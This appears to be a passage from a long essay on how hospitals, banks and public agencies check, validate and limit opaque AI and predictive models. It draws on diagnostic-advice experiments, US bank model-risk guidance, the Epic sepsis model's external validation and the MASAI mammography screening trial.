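In an experiment, researchers can set the right answer in advance, as Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues did for COPD, a chronic lung disease, in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?*. In their main experiment, 47 novices (medical students and doctors in their first year of practice) each diagnosed three patients. They had no AI advice for the first. For the other two, a computer system recommended "COPD" or "NO COPD", once correctly and once wrongly, in random order. The researchers told participants that the advice was 90% accurate. Participants saw the advice beside a CT image and a table of lung measurements, both of which pointed to the correct diagnosis, so they always had independent evidence against the wrong advice.

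Many of them did not use it. They were right in 77% of cases without advice, 90% with correct advice and 55% with wrong advice. The gain from correct advice was marginally significant, but the loss from wrong advice was clear. Of the 44 participants who noticed the wrong advice, 36 had first leaned towards the right diagnosis and only 24 ended up with it, so at least 12 gave up a correct answer.

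Because half the advice was wrong by design, the participants' overall score says little about ordinary practice. If a share p of the advice is correct, and people respond to it as these novices did, their expected accuracy is

accuracy = 0.905p + 0.545(1 − p)

Jussupow and colleagues calculate that with advice that is right 90% of the time, the novices would reach about 87%, well above what they managed alone. But anyone who simply copied that advice would reach 90%. The same formula gives the other rows of this table:

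| Share of advice that is correct | Working alone | Examining the advice | Copying the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 76% | 60% |
| 70% | 77% | 80% | 70% |
| 80% | 77% | 83% | 80% |
| 90% | 77% | 87% | 90% |

On these figures, examining the advice is the best of the three policies when about 61% to 85% of it is correct. Below that range the novices do better working alone, and above it they do better copying the advice. To beat copying when 90% of the advice is correct, they would have to reach the right diagnosis in about 86% of the cases where the advice is wrong, compared with the 55% they managed.

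The exact limits deserve little trust, since they come from a few dozen novices and three patients. People may also become less careful when errors are rare, which would make the figures for examining outputs too high. Still, the calculation shows that examining each output helps only if professionals catch enough of the model's errors to make up for the correct outputs they reject, and an organisation can test whether its own professionals do.

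### How the doctors reasoned about a disagreement

The participants thought aloud as they worked, so Jussupow and colleagues could follow how they dealt with advice that contradicted them. The researchers focused on metacognition, which is how people monitor and control their own thinking. A doctor can ask how well she is reasoning and how well the system has done. In the study, wrong diagnoses often followed when doctors neglected one of these questions or answered it without going back to the data.

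Some participants only compared how much they trusted themselves with how much they trusted the AI. One correctly concluded that a patient had COPD, then saw that the system disagreed. She asked herself how accurate she and the tool each were, reasoned that she was no expert on the disease, and changed her answer without looking at the scan again. Others trusted themselves more and dismissed the advice just as quickly.

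Other participants re-examined the data, but only to support one side. Some reviewed the evidence for their own first view and never considered why the system might differ. Another tried to justify the system's advice. He had seen signs of COPD, but when the system wrongly recommended "NO COPD" he settled on emphysema, a milder diagnosis that let him agree with the advice while still reporting that something was wrong. Emphysema can be a symptom of COPD, and in practice his answer could have prevented the patient from getting treatment.

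Another participant rejected wrong advice because she thought that one lung density figure had misled the system. Her conclusion was right but her reason was mistaken, because that figure, like all the others, was consistent with the correct diagnosis. The allocators at Tapestry did something similar when they made up stories about the moving average. The same habit would have led her to reject correct advice. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that requiring professionals to say why they overrule a result might encourage them to question it properly. It might, but this participant could easily have met that requirement by giving her mistaken reason.

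The most careful participants tested both their own view and the system's against all the data. One of them deliberately formed her opinion without looking at the advice. When she saw that the system disagreed, she admitted that this confused her a little, went through the whole scan again and kept her correct diagnosis.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to how well they had checked the advice. Those who explained the advice away rated their confidence at 3.34 on average, about the same as those who weighed both sides (3.30). Those who only defended their first view averaged 2.13, although many of them were right. A head of department who asks doctors how sure they are would therefore learn little about how well they had checked.

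Jussupow and colleagues also had another 21 novices make a first diagnosis from the scan and the measurements before seeing the advice, much as the radiologists at Urbanside did. Fewer of these novices based their opinion on the advice, but more ignored it when it contradicted their diagnosis. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the first group. Diagnosing first still has a practical advantage, because the organisation can record the judgement made before the advice was seen.

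Experienced radiologists were not significantly more accurate than the novices. The twelve radiologists, who had about nine years of practice on average, ignored contradictory advice more often than the novices did, even when it was correct. However, eight of the twelve saw the advice last, an order that also made novices more likely to ignore it. The group was too small to show how much of the difference in ignoring advice came from experience.

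### Who does the questioning

The experiment tested doctors one at a time, but in many organisations one person runs the software and another interprets the result. *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide* (Anthony, 2021) reports a two-year study of four groups in an investment bank that used software to produce financial analyses. In some groups, junior bankers assembled the material and ran the software, and only senior bankers interpreted the results. In the others, junior bankers also interpreted the results, and their seniors gave them feedback on their reasoning and choices.

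Where the bankers split the work, both juniors and seniors took the algorithms in their software for granted and did not understand them. In the groups that interpreted results together, bankers were aware of the algorithms and understood how they could affect an analysis. To see why this might happen, suppose a program values a company from the share prices of similar firms and automatically drops the three most unusual ones. A junior banker who only runs the program may notice this but have no reason to mention it, and a senior banker who sees only the final value can't notice it. If the junior has to explain the value to the senior, the missing firms are likely to come up.

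The groups that took their software for granted still had their own ways of confirming that an analysis was trustworthy, but Anthony found that bankers could follow these without understanding the calculations. A bank may therefore have staff who routinely check every output even though nobody on the team knows what the software does to the numbers.

Treating the software as closed also affected the bankers' analyses. It held back the juniors' expertise, with consequences for their careers. This is a problem for the view that professionals should examine each output, which depends on having enough people who can do so. Splitting the work may save senior staff time now but leave the bank with fewer capable examiners in ten years.

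The study covers one bank, and understanding an algorithm's effects doesn't guarantee a better valuation. The bankers who shared the work also show that people could understand this software if their jobs gave them reason to. People could not come to understand a neural network that reads scans in the same way, but junior radiologists could still learn to test its results by practising in front of a senior colleague.

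Such habits may be lost when staff change. In her dissertation, *Three Essays on the Relationship Between Technological Tools and Knowledge Work*, Anthony (2018) traced one group's use of technology over time and found that departures prompted the changes in it. If a lung department relies mainly on the habits of a few senior radiologists to question its tool, the hospital would have to teach those habits to their successors before the radiologists leave.

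## The view that a model should be judged by its measured results

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that a hospital judging an AI system should care more about tested accuracy than about explanation. He uses aspirin and lithium as examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and researchers are still uncertain why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. Doctors had good reason to use both drugs anyway, because patients who took them did better.

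Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because these often precede sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then found that patients on two of these drugs died more often than patients on a placebo. The allocators at Tapestry made a similar but less harmful mistake when they trusted their own explanations of the moving average.

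Even someone who wants professionals to examine each output needs measured results, because they can only tell whether the checking helps by counting cases. A bank can also test a neural network, a simple scorecard and its own loan officers on the same past loans, and see which does best without understanding how that one works.

The comparison with drugs holds only if somebody tests the model. A drug company must run trials before it sells a new drug, but many models reach their users without similar testing. A drug also stays the same after its trial, whereas developers may retrain a model after it is tested, and users may apply it to people unlike those in the test. US bank regulators have set out in some detail how organisations should deal with these problems.

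### Model validation in American banks

From 2011 until April 2026, the main document was *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The regulators worried that models could be wrong, and that people could misuse sound models or misunderstand their limits. They asked banks to validate models in three ways.

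Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate how likely each borrower is to default within a year. Reviewers assess its conceptual soundness by checking whether the design, data and choice of variables fit published research and industry practice. They might notice that all the data come from years of low unemployment. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still suits its use after products, customers or markets change, for example when the bank starts lending to freelancers through an app.

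Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what borrowers did, using a period that the developers did not use to build it. Say the model gave 2,000 borrowers a 3% chance of default each, so the bank expected 60 defaults and got 84. If borrowers default independently, the standard deviation of that count is

√(2,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 7.6

The bank therefore saw about three standard deviations more defaults than it expected, which would rarely happen by chance if borrowers defaulted independently. They don't, because a recession hits many of them at once. The bank therefore can't tell from the figure of 84 alone whether the model is bad or the year was. A reviewer who knows that the model was built only on data from good years has a fair idea of where to look for the problem.

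Somebody then has to act on it. The regulators' guiding principle was effective challenge, which they said depends on incentives, competence and influence. Any of these could fail at the bank. A validator whose bonus rises with the volume of loans may decide that 84 is close enough to 60. Another may not know how to test the difference. A third may explain the problem well but be ignored by the head of lending. To guard against the first problem, the Federal Reserve wanted validators who generally had no part in building or using the model and no stake in the outcome. It also proposed to judge the quality of validation partly by what the bank did about the problems that reviewers found.

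The regulators also considered models that a bank cannot test well, perhaps because it has too little data. They suggested that the bank adjust the model's output to be more cautious, give that output less weight, restrict the model's use or require a second model alongside it. In effect, the bank decides how far all its loan officers should trust the score, instead of leaving each of them to judge.

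SR 11-7 only partly reflected the view that a model should be judged by its results. It also called for reviewers to examine the model's theory and logic, and for documentation good enough for an outsider to understand how the model operates. A small scorecard can easily meet that standard, but a neural network with millions of parameters can meet it only if reviewers interpret "how the model operates" fairly loosely.

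### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the old guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps outcomes analysis, monitoring and effective challenge. For opaque models, the main change is in how to assess conceptual soundness. The agencies now accept that evaluating the theory matters for some models, but that interpretability measures or benchmarking against other models may be more practical for others.

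A bank could benchmark a neural network by running it and a plain scorecard on the same applicants, then investigating the cases where the two differ most. This is a sensible use of reviewers' time but a weaker guarantee of accuracy, because two models built from the same loan records can share errors that the comparison would miss. Interpretability measures can also mislead reviewers, as the handbag example showed, so neither method can replace comparing the network's predictions with actual loan outcomes.

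The new guidance is looser in other respects as well.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks concerned | All that the Federal Reserve supervises, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model and its use |
| Independence | Validators generally have no part in building or using the model | Rigour of the review counts for more than the bank's organisational structure |
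| Assessing the design | Consistent with published research and sound industry practice | Interpretability measures or benchmarking may be more practical for some models |

The guidance may still be relevant to a smaller bank that uses many complex models or does business outside ordinary community banking. It is not binding, and the agencies state that they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it. They may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

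A reasonable argument for this is that yearly reviews of trivial models leave a bank's validators less time for the model that approves mortgages. The agencies also ask for the most rigorous oversight where a model matters most. The danger is that the change could weaken effective challenge. The people who want a model in use usually have more influence than the people who test it, and validators can no longer argue that the regulator expects an annual review. The effect will depend on the bank. The agencies say they based the revision on supervisory experience and industry feedback, which is weaker evidence than they ask banks to collect about a credit score.

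### Buying a model without seeing inside it

Many banks buy their models, and the vendor may keep the code, the data and the method to itself. The Federal Reserve accepts this but holds that the same principles apply. The bank or an outside party should validate the product, learn what it can about the design and the development data, and keep comparing outputs with outcomes.

One advantage of judging a model by its results is that the test does not require access to the code. A bank could send the vendor 5,000 old loan applications with the repayment records removed, then compare the model's scores with whether the loans were repaid. If the vendor refused even this test, that would be useful for the bank to know before signing a contract.

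The test has two gaps. The vendor may have trained its model on some of the same loans, for instance through a credit bureau, which would inflate the scores. The vendor may also change the model after the test. According to PYMNTS's *Exam Prep*, state examiners may ask to see the software and vendor inventories of a bank that claims to use no AI, since a vendor could have added it in a routine update. The vendor may also rent its model from another company, with which the bank has no contract. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* therefore suggests contract terms on notice of material changes, audit rights, downstream AI providers and liability for harm. With notice of changes, a bank can at least repeat its test.

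Small buyers may not be able to get such terms. On 11 September 2026 the banking agencies proposed new guidance on suppliers of all kinds. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* reports that it would let banks accept some remaining risk where reducing it is impractical or alternatives are limited. Like SR 26-2, it would not be enforceable. Comments were due by 16 November, but on 13 November the agencies extended the deadline (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

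### The systems that SR 26-2 leaves out

A footnote to SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, on the grounds that both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are to rely on their existing governance to decide what controls these systems need. So the guidance covers a neural network that scores loans but not a chatbot that explains loans to customers.

The agencies had already asked banks in March 2021 how they used and governed AI. The OCC's bulletin on the new guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), said the agencies planned another request for information "in the near future", this time covering generative and agentic systems. That request had probably not appeared by mid-November, since Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a law firm's account dated 16 November, describes the regulatory background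 without mentioning it. The FDIC separately asked for comments on how it examines banks' information technology, and mentioned agentic AI in doing so.

By June, examiners were already asking banks to map their uses of AI in areas such as lending and sanctions screening, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. On 4 November the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners named after the federal government's new term for AI. It concentrates on generative and agentic systems and sorts uses into four illustrative tiers of risk. It creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. State bank supervisors had published their own framework in September.

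According to Steptoe, the OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary or its behaviour changes with updates, prompts or a vendor's modifications. Suppose a bank tests a chatbot on 1,000 customer questions in March and finds that 95% of its answers are correct. The chatbot may answer the same question differently on another day, so the bank should have asked each question several times. If the vendor updates the system in April, the 95% figure describes a product the bank no longer uses. Somebody also has to decide whether each answer was correct, which takes far more work than checking whether a borrower repaid a loan.

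The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* lists the kinds of evidence that examiners may look for, including independent challenge, tests in which people try to make the system fail, and tests in which one language model grades another. Automatic grading makes frequent retesting affordable, but the bank then has a second opaque model to validate. (The framework also covers human oversight of agents.)

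### How many cases a test needs

Organisations often underestimate how much evidence it takes to compare two good models. Suppose one is right 90% of the time and the other 92%. By the usual conventions, a test should have only a 5% chance of finding a difference between models that are in fact equal (the significance level), and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size (the power). If each model reads its own set of cases, and p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, the number of cases each model needs is about

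7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the two conventions. With 0.90 and 0.92, this is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0736) / 0.0004, or about 3,200 cases for each model. Because the formula squares the gap, small gaps are very expensive:

| Accuracies to tell apart | Cases per model |
|---|---|
| 90% and 95% | about 430 |
| 90% and 92% | about 3,200 |
| 90% and 91% | about 13,500 |

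An organisation needs far fewer test cases to compare two models if it gives both the same ones. Only the cases that one model gets right and the other gets wrong then help to show which is better. If only the better model is right in 4% of cases, and only the worse model in 2%, about 1,200 shared cases are enough.

Rare conditions create a different problem. A hospital that buys a cancer detection tool mostly wants to know its sensitivity, the share of true cancers that it finds. To estimate a sensitivity near 90% to within 5 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, the hospital needs

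1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138 true cases

If 1% of the people a clinic screens have cancer, the clinic has to screen about 13,800 people to include 138 with the disease. At 60 people each working day, that would take 230 working days. The clinic would then know only that the AI tool misses between 5 and 15 cancers in every 100. To measure the miss rate as precisely for a group that makes up a tenth of its patients, it would have to screen 138,000 people.

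The clinic could take 138 known cancers from its archive instead, and many developers do something like this. But the archive leaves out the cancers that everybody missed, and a second reader would be most useful in those cases.

Small tests are still worth running, because they can show that a tool is much worse than its vendor claims. A tool with a true sensitivity of 90% has a less than 1 in 2,000 chance of finding 12 or fewer of 20 cancers. A hospital that gets this result can contact the vendor without first testing another 118 cases.

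### Whether hospitals test, and the Epic sepsis model

Many hospitals test the models they use, but far from all do. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 65% of 2,425 hospitals surveyed in 2023 used predictive models. Of those, 61% said they had checked accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% said they had checked for bias on such data. Hospitals that built their own models or had high operating margins were more likely to test. A later federal brief, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), found that about four in five hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 evaluated it for accuracy. All these figures are self-reported, and a hospital could answer "yes" however few cases it had tested.

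The standard example of the danger of skipping this step is a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold the model, and hundreds of hospitals used it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019.

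Wong and colleagues measured the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but they found 0.63. At a threshold within the range that Epic recommended, the model raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays yet missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. Only about 12% of its alerts were right, so staff would have had to look at eight patients to find one with sepsis. Only 183 of the cases it caught were patients whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

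That last number matters more than the AUC, because a model that flags patients whom doctors are already treating can look accurate without changing their care. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) found that much of the apparent accuracy of Epic's model disappeared when it counted only predictions made before doctors had recognised the illness. Doctors' orders for tests and drugs go into the patient's record, so a model that uses the record can pick up signs that they already suspect sepsis.

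Epic disputed the 2021 findings. It later overhauled the model and advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients' data before using it. The 2021 figures therefore don't measure how well the current version works, but they show that a vendor's measurements may not hold in another hospital, and that no outsider had published a test on this scale before the model was in wide use. Different definitions of sepsis may explain part of the gap between Epic's figures and the 2021 ones. No test can fully avoid this problem, because somebody has to decide which patients had sepsis.

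### When the right answers are doubtful

To measure a model's accuracy, an organisation needs a list of correct answers. Developers call these answers the "ground truth", and in medicine they are often experienced doctors' opinions. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) object in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* that such answers record what experts concluded but not how they reached a good judgement.

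The researchers spent eleven months of 2019 at Urbanside, the same teaching hospital where they watched radiologists question AI results, this time following the managers who were choosing tools. The managers, most of whom also practised as radiologists, evaluated five tools, all with good published figures. The bone-age tool had an AUC of 0.989, and a mammogram tool beat radiologists by 0.11. At first the managers judged the tools as this view recommends. They compared AUCs, asked how experienced the people who labelled the data were, and ran pilots on the hospital's own patients.

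All five pilots disappointed the managers. One called the output of a tool that outlines brain tumours "atrocious" because it included half the scalp and missed the important parts of the tumour. So far this is a success for local testing, which caught problems that the published figures had not shown.

The managers then looked at the labels. In the mammogram study, the comparison radiologists had not seen patients' earlier images, because the developers wanted a fair comparison with a tool that saw only the current one. Radiologists regard skipping the earlier images as malpractice in real work, so the tool had beaten people who could not do their job properly. In the pilots, the managers had used their own colleagues' opinions as the correct answers, and they began to doubt those too. They could not agree on where the edges of a brain tumour lay. One said of bone-age estimates that she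 had "no idea how good we [experts] are".

Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose every case is either normal or abnormal, a tool is right with probability a, the labels are right with probability b, and their errors are independent. The tool will agree with the labels in a share of cases equal to

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If a tool is right 95% of the time and is tested against the labels of a radiologist who is right 90% of the time, it scores 0.855 + 0.005, or 86%. The tool is more accurate than the radiologist, but its score is lower than her actual accuracy. A tool that copied all her mistakes would score 100%. Lebovitz and colleagues cite research that puts diagnostic errors at 10% to 20% of cases, so 90% is a fair assumption. Even with a million scans, the tool's score would still settle at 86%.

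The poor pilot results are therefore open to doubt as well. According to the study, the developers of the two breast cancer tools had used relatively strong labels, with biopsies for one and biopsies or a year's follow-up for the other, while the hospital's pilots relied mostly on a single radiologist's judgement. The hospital's own test may explain some of the poor results, though it can hardly explain the scalp result.

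The managers still went ahead with three of the five tools. They considered what each tool would replace and what harm its mistakes could do. A tool that sorted chest x-rays so that radiologists read urgent ones sooner could mark some ordinary cases as urgent without much harm, since a radiologist would still read every image. They kept the bone-age and brain tumour tools under consideration because the existing methods were so unreliable. One manager thought almost anything would improve on the way they measured tumours. They saw no clear benefit from the two breast tools to weigh against the possible errors, and the one for ultrasound images seemed to slow radiologists down.

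The decision on the chest tool seems sound. The case for the brain tumour tool is much weaker, because the old method's flaws do not show that the new tool is better, and the pilot had given the managers a reason to think it was not. They also hoped the tool would save time, but the pilot had not measured that.

Lebovitz and colleagues' objection counts against accuracy figures based on experts' opinions, but much less against measured results in general. A hospital can check a tool's output against biopsies and later illness. It can also compare radiologists who have the tool with radiologists who don't, letting both groups use earlier images and everything else they normally would. Such checks aren't always possible. Bone age has no outside check at all, and sometimes the decision itself prevents anyone from seeing the outcome, as when a bank turns down an applicant and never learns whether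 she would have repaid. Evidence can also be slow to arrive. One of the breast imaging managers pointed out that it takes at least a year to learn whether a scan the tool marked as clear really was clear.

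## The view that the model's tasks and powers should be limited

An organisation that has to wait a year for evidence about a model can still decide today what the model may do. The chest x-ray tool at Urbanside, for example, could change the order in which radiologists read the images, but they still read every one. People who favour such limits argue that nobody needs to understand a model if the organisation controls the conditions under which it acts.

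The best argument for this view is that an organisation can limit the harm from a new model's mistakes in advance by choosing what to use it for, even without knowing how often it will make them. Suppose an agency has 1,000 documents to process and can't tell whether its model will get 2% or 10% of them wrong. If a clerk can spot and correct each mistake in a minute, the higher error rate adds 80 minutes of work. If each mistake closes down somebody's company, even 2% is far too many.

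Limits can also prevent harm that an explainable model would still cause. *Challenges of Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box AI Systems* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2020) describes an Australian system that miscalculated welfare debts because it combined two incompatible data sources. The algorithm was simple enough to explain, but nobody had told the staff or the citizens that the sources did not match. A ban on combining them would have prevented the errors, whether or not anyone understood the algorithm.

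### From factory robots to software

The term "envelopment" comes from robotics. A robot's work envelope is the space that its arm or tool can reach, and factories often mark it with stripes on the floor. If everyone stays outside the stripes, the robot does not need to recognise people. Asatiani and colleagues connect this to the cybernetics researcher Ashby's principle that, roughly, a machine needs at least as many possible responses as there are situations it will meet. A factory can satisfy the principle by building a more capable robot or, much more cheaply, by using stripes to reduce the number of situations the robot must handle.

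The philosopher Luciano Floridi extended the idea to AI. One of his examples is the dishwasher, which works well because it does its job inside a closed box. A humanoid robot at the sink would have to avoid scratching the non-stick pan or washing a tablet computer left among the plates.

Floridi described the conditions under which machines succeed, and Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, argues that opaque AI is acceptable under the same conditions. He says that to set the limits, people need to know five things about a model: its training data, its inputs, its outputs, its function and its boundaries, meaning the situations in which it will operate. They don't need to know how it gets from input to output. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can only make legal Go moves, so its opaque reasoning puts no one at risk.

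Robbins would also accept an unexplained program that classifies photographs of moles as malignant or not, if it does better than dermatologists and people know whose skin was in the training photographs. But he thinks a rejected loan applicant deserves reasons, so even he does not believe limits can always replace explanations.

His argument is weaker on what people do with a model's outputs. He discusses a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, and says that if it misses one, the caller is no worse off than without the program. That is true only if the call handler listens as carefully as she would without it. If she relaxes because the program has not raised an alert, she may miss an arrest she would otherwise have caught.

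### Eight projects at the Danish Business Authority

Asatiani and colleagues studied the Danish Business Authority, an agency with about 700 employees that keeps a register of some 809,000 companies. They held 21 interviews there between August 2018 and October 2020. One of the researchers, a doctoral student partly funded by the agency, also spent about every other working day there.

The study covered eight projects. Two used models that read images, one to check whether someone had signed the document that sets up a company and the other to read identity documents. Five more used models to find problems. One looked for likely fraud among new companies, two for different kinds of accounting violation, one for wrong industry codes (about a quarter of the codes were wrong) and one for companies heading for bankruptcy. The eighth project was to recommend content on the agency's website, and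 its developers had not yet chosen a model.

The signature checker shows why a model's task needs limits. When an outside evaluator gave it a picture of a wooden toy animal, it classified the picture as a signed document. Its developers had trained it only on scans and photographs of black-and-white documents, so its answers to anything else were unpredictable. The agency then added a filter to remove images that don't show a paper document. The checker would still misclassify a picture of a toy, but the filter should stop such pictures from reaching it.

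The agency limits training data by not letting its models learn continuously from new cases. Staff train a model to a certain level and then leave it unchanged until they decide to retrain it. This stops a model from picking up a bias unnoticed, and it means the version in use is the one staff tested. However, retraining takes a lot of staff time.

The agency used a program it had not written to read identity documents. People sent in photographs with varied lighting and backgrounds, and the first results were very bad. The developers found that the program was sensitive to the angle of the picture, so they had the system rotate each image before reading it, which made the results more reliable.

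The agency limits its models' outputs by never letting a model make a final decision. The signature checker gives probabilities, and a case worker looks at the document and decides. If a company asks why its document was rejected, she can say that she looked and found no signature, so nobody has to explain the neural network. This works well because a case worker can check for a signature at a glance. She has no quick way to check a 70% probability of fraud. The agency has a person verify both kinds of output, but this gives much better protection for signature checks than for fraud predictions.

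Case workers can also adjust some of the models. The data scientists suggest a threshold, which case workers can raise or lower. Case workers can also "mute" a model, and when they muted one whose output was no use to them, the data scientists took it down and retrained it. A team leader thought these powers had done a lot to get staff to accept the technology.

Suppose an agency's model lists every new company with a fraud probability above 60%. It lists 50 companies a week, but the agency's team can investigate only 20, so the team raises the threshold to 80%, which cuts the list to 20. This is a sensible use of the team's time, but the threshold now depends on how many companies the team can investigate, and nobody knows how much fraud there is among the other 30. The agency could estimate this by investigating a few of them at random.

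The researchers found no discussion of the fifth kind of limit, on what a model may be used for, probably because the law already defines what the agency may do. A private company would have to set this limit itself. For example, a phone company that builds a model to find customers who are about to leave could also use it to raise prices for those who aren't.

The study shows that an agency could use neural networks within limits that its staff found practical. It doesn't show how much harm the limits prevented, because it doesn't compare error rates with and without them and could not follow the long-term effects. Most of the interviews were with people who built or managed the models. Asatiani and colleagues also warn that managers should make a serious effort to find an accurate interpretable model before they put limits around an opaque one.

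### Who sets the limits

The agency split the work among four groups. Data scientists in its Machine Learning Lab built prototypes with help from case workers, who knew the subject. The case workers evaluated each model and were responsible for its correctness and retraining. A steering committee decided which models to put into use and when. Outside contractors then installed and maintained the models.

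Under this arrangement, the data scientists could not put their own model into use, and the people who had to work with a bad model could get it withdrawn. This arrangement is less strict than the independent validation that regulators have asked of banks, because the case workers judged models they had helped develop. It also left outside contractors maintaining models they had not built, so the agency had to document the limits well enough for the contractors to follow them.

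To set a sensible limit, an organisation needs to know where the model is weak and how people really do the work, and often no single person knows both. *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability* (Rinta-Kahila, Asadi Someh and colleagues, 2025) examines how three organisations handled this. An Australian tax office had a model that predicted who would fall behind on land tax, an Australian hospital was piloting one that flagged emergency patients at risk of sepsis, and an American conglomerate used one to check contractors' safety documents. Based on 15 interviews with 11 people, the paper identifies three mechanisms for closing the gaps in knowledge.

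Data scientists and experts in the field can develop a shared understanding by explaining their work to each other. Tax staff described each step of debt collection to the data scientists and learned in return that even a 90% probability that someone would become a debtor did not justify sending letters automatically. The staff therefore understood why the model's powers were limited in this way.

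The second mechanism is discovering new knowledge about the field. Nurses had been using simple cut-offs for sepsis, counting a pulse above 120 as a sign of it but not a pulse of 119. Work on the model showed that such cut-offs were poor guides. At the conglomerate, an expert who had written the criteria for safety documents disagreed with the output of an early version of the model, then reread the text and found that the output was correct. Like the loan officer who can look up a repayment, this expert could check the facts.

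The third mechanism is changing how people work. The tax office learned that some people under 35 were not paying because its letters went to old addresses. It switched to email for that age group, and more of them paid on time. The hospital team had assumed that nurses regularly checked on patients in the waiting area, but discovered that the nurses were too busy.

I would not want a limit to depend on those rounds. A hospital might decide that its model could safely miss some patients because a nurse would see everyone anyway, and so rely on a check that did not take place.

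These accounts come from people involved in the projects, and the long-term results are unknown. An organisation also needs some say in how the model is built to use these mechanisms. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues point out that an organisation that buys a chatbot off the shelf may have very little.

### One radiologist or two

An organisation can also vary the limits by risk, using the model's score to decide how much human attention each case gets. Researchers in Sweden tested this in a randomised trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence).

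In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software gave each scan a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a later study of the same software. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, but it never cleared a woman by itself.

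Suppose a screening programme has 100,000 scans, and 10% of them get the top score. With two radiologists for every scan, there are 200,000 readings. Under the new rule there are 90,000 + 2 × 10,000 = 110,000, which is 45% fewer. In general, if a share d of the scans gets two readers, the saving is

(1 − d) / 2

so it can never be more than half while every scan has at least one reader. The trial's actual saving was 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

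*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two methods between April 2021 and December 2022. Its main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening found nothing, either before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The first row of the table comes from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

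| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI-supported reading did not raise the rate of interval cancers by 20% or more. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The method met that standard because 1.18 is below 1.20. Lund University's headline was "Fewer missed cancer cases", based on 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, but a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance. At the upper end of the interval, AI-supported reading would lead to about 17 more interval cancers among 53,000 women.

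The rise in cancers found at screening is much clearer, but harder to interpret. The sensitivity figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76, yet there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. The other 65 or so would presumably have come to light later, or never. Early detection can save a woman's life, but it leads to unnecessary treatment if the cancer is harmless. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That seems likely, but two years of follow-up is too short to confirm it.

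The trial also tested the sorting and the marks together. The marks may have helped a single radiologist find cancers she would otherwise have missed, so a clinic that used only the scores could get worse results.

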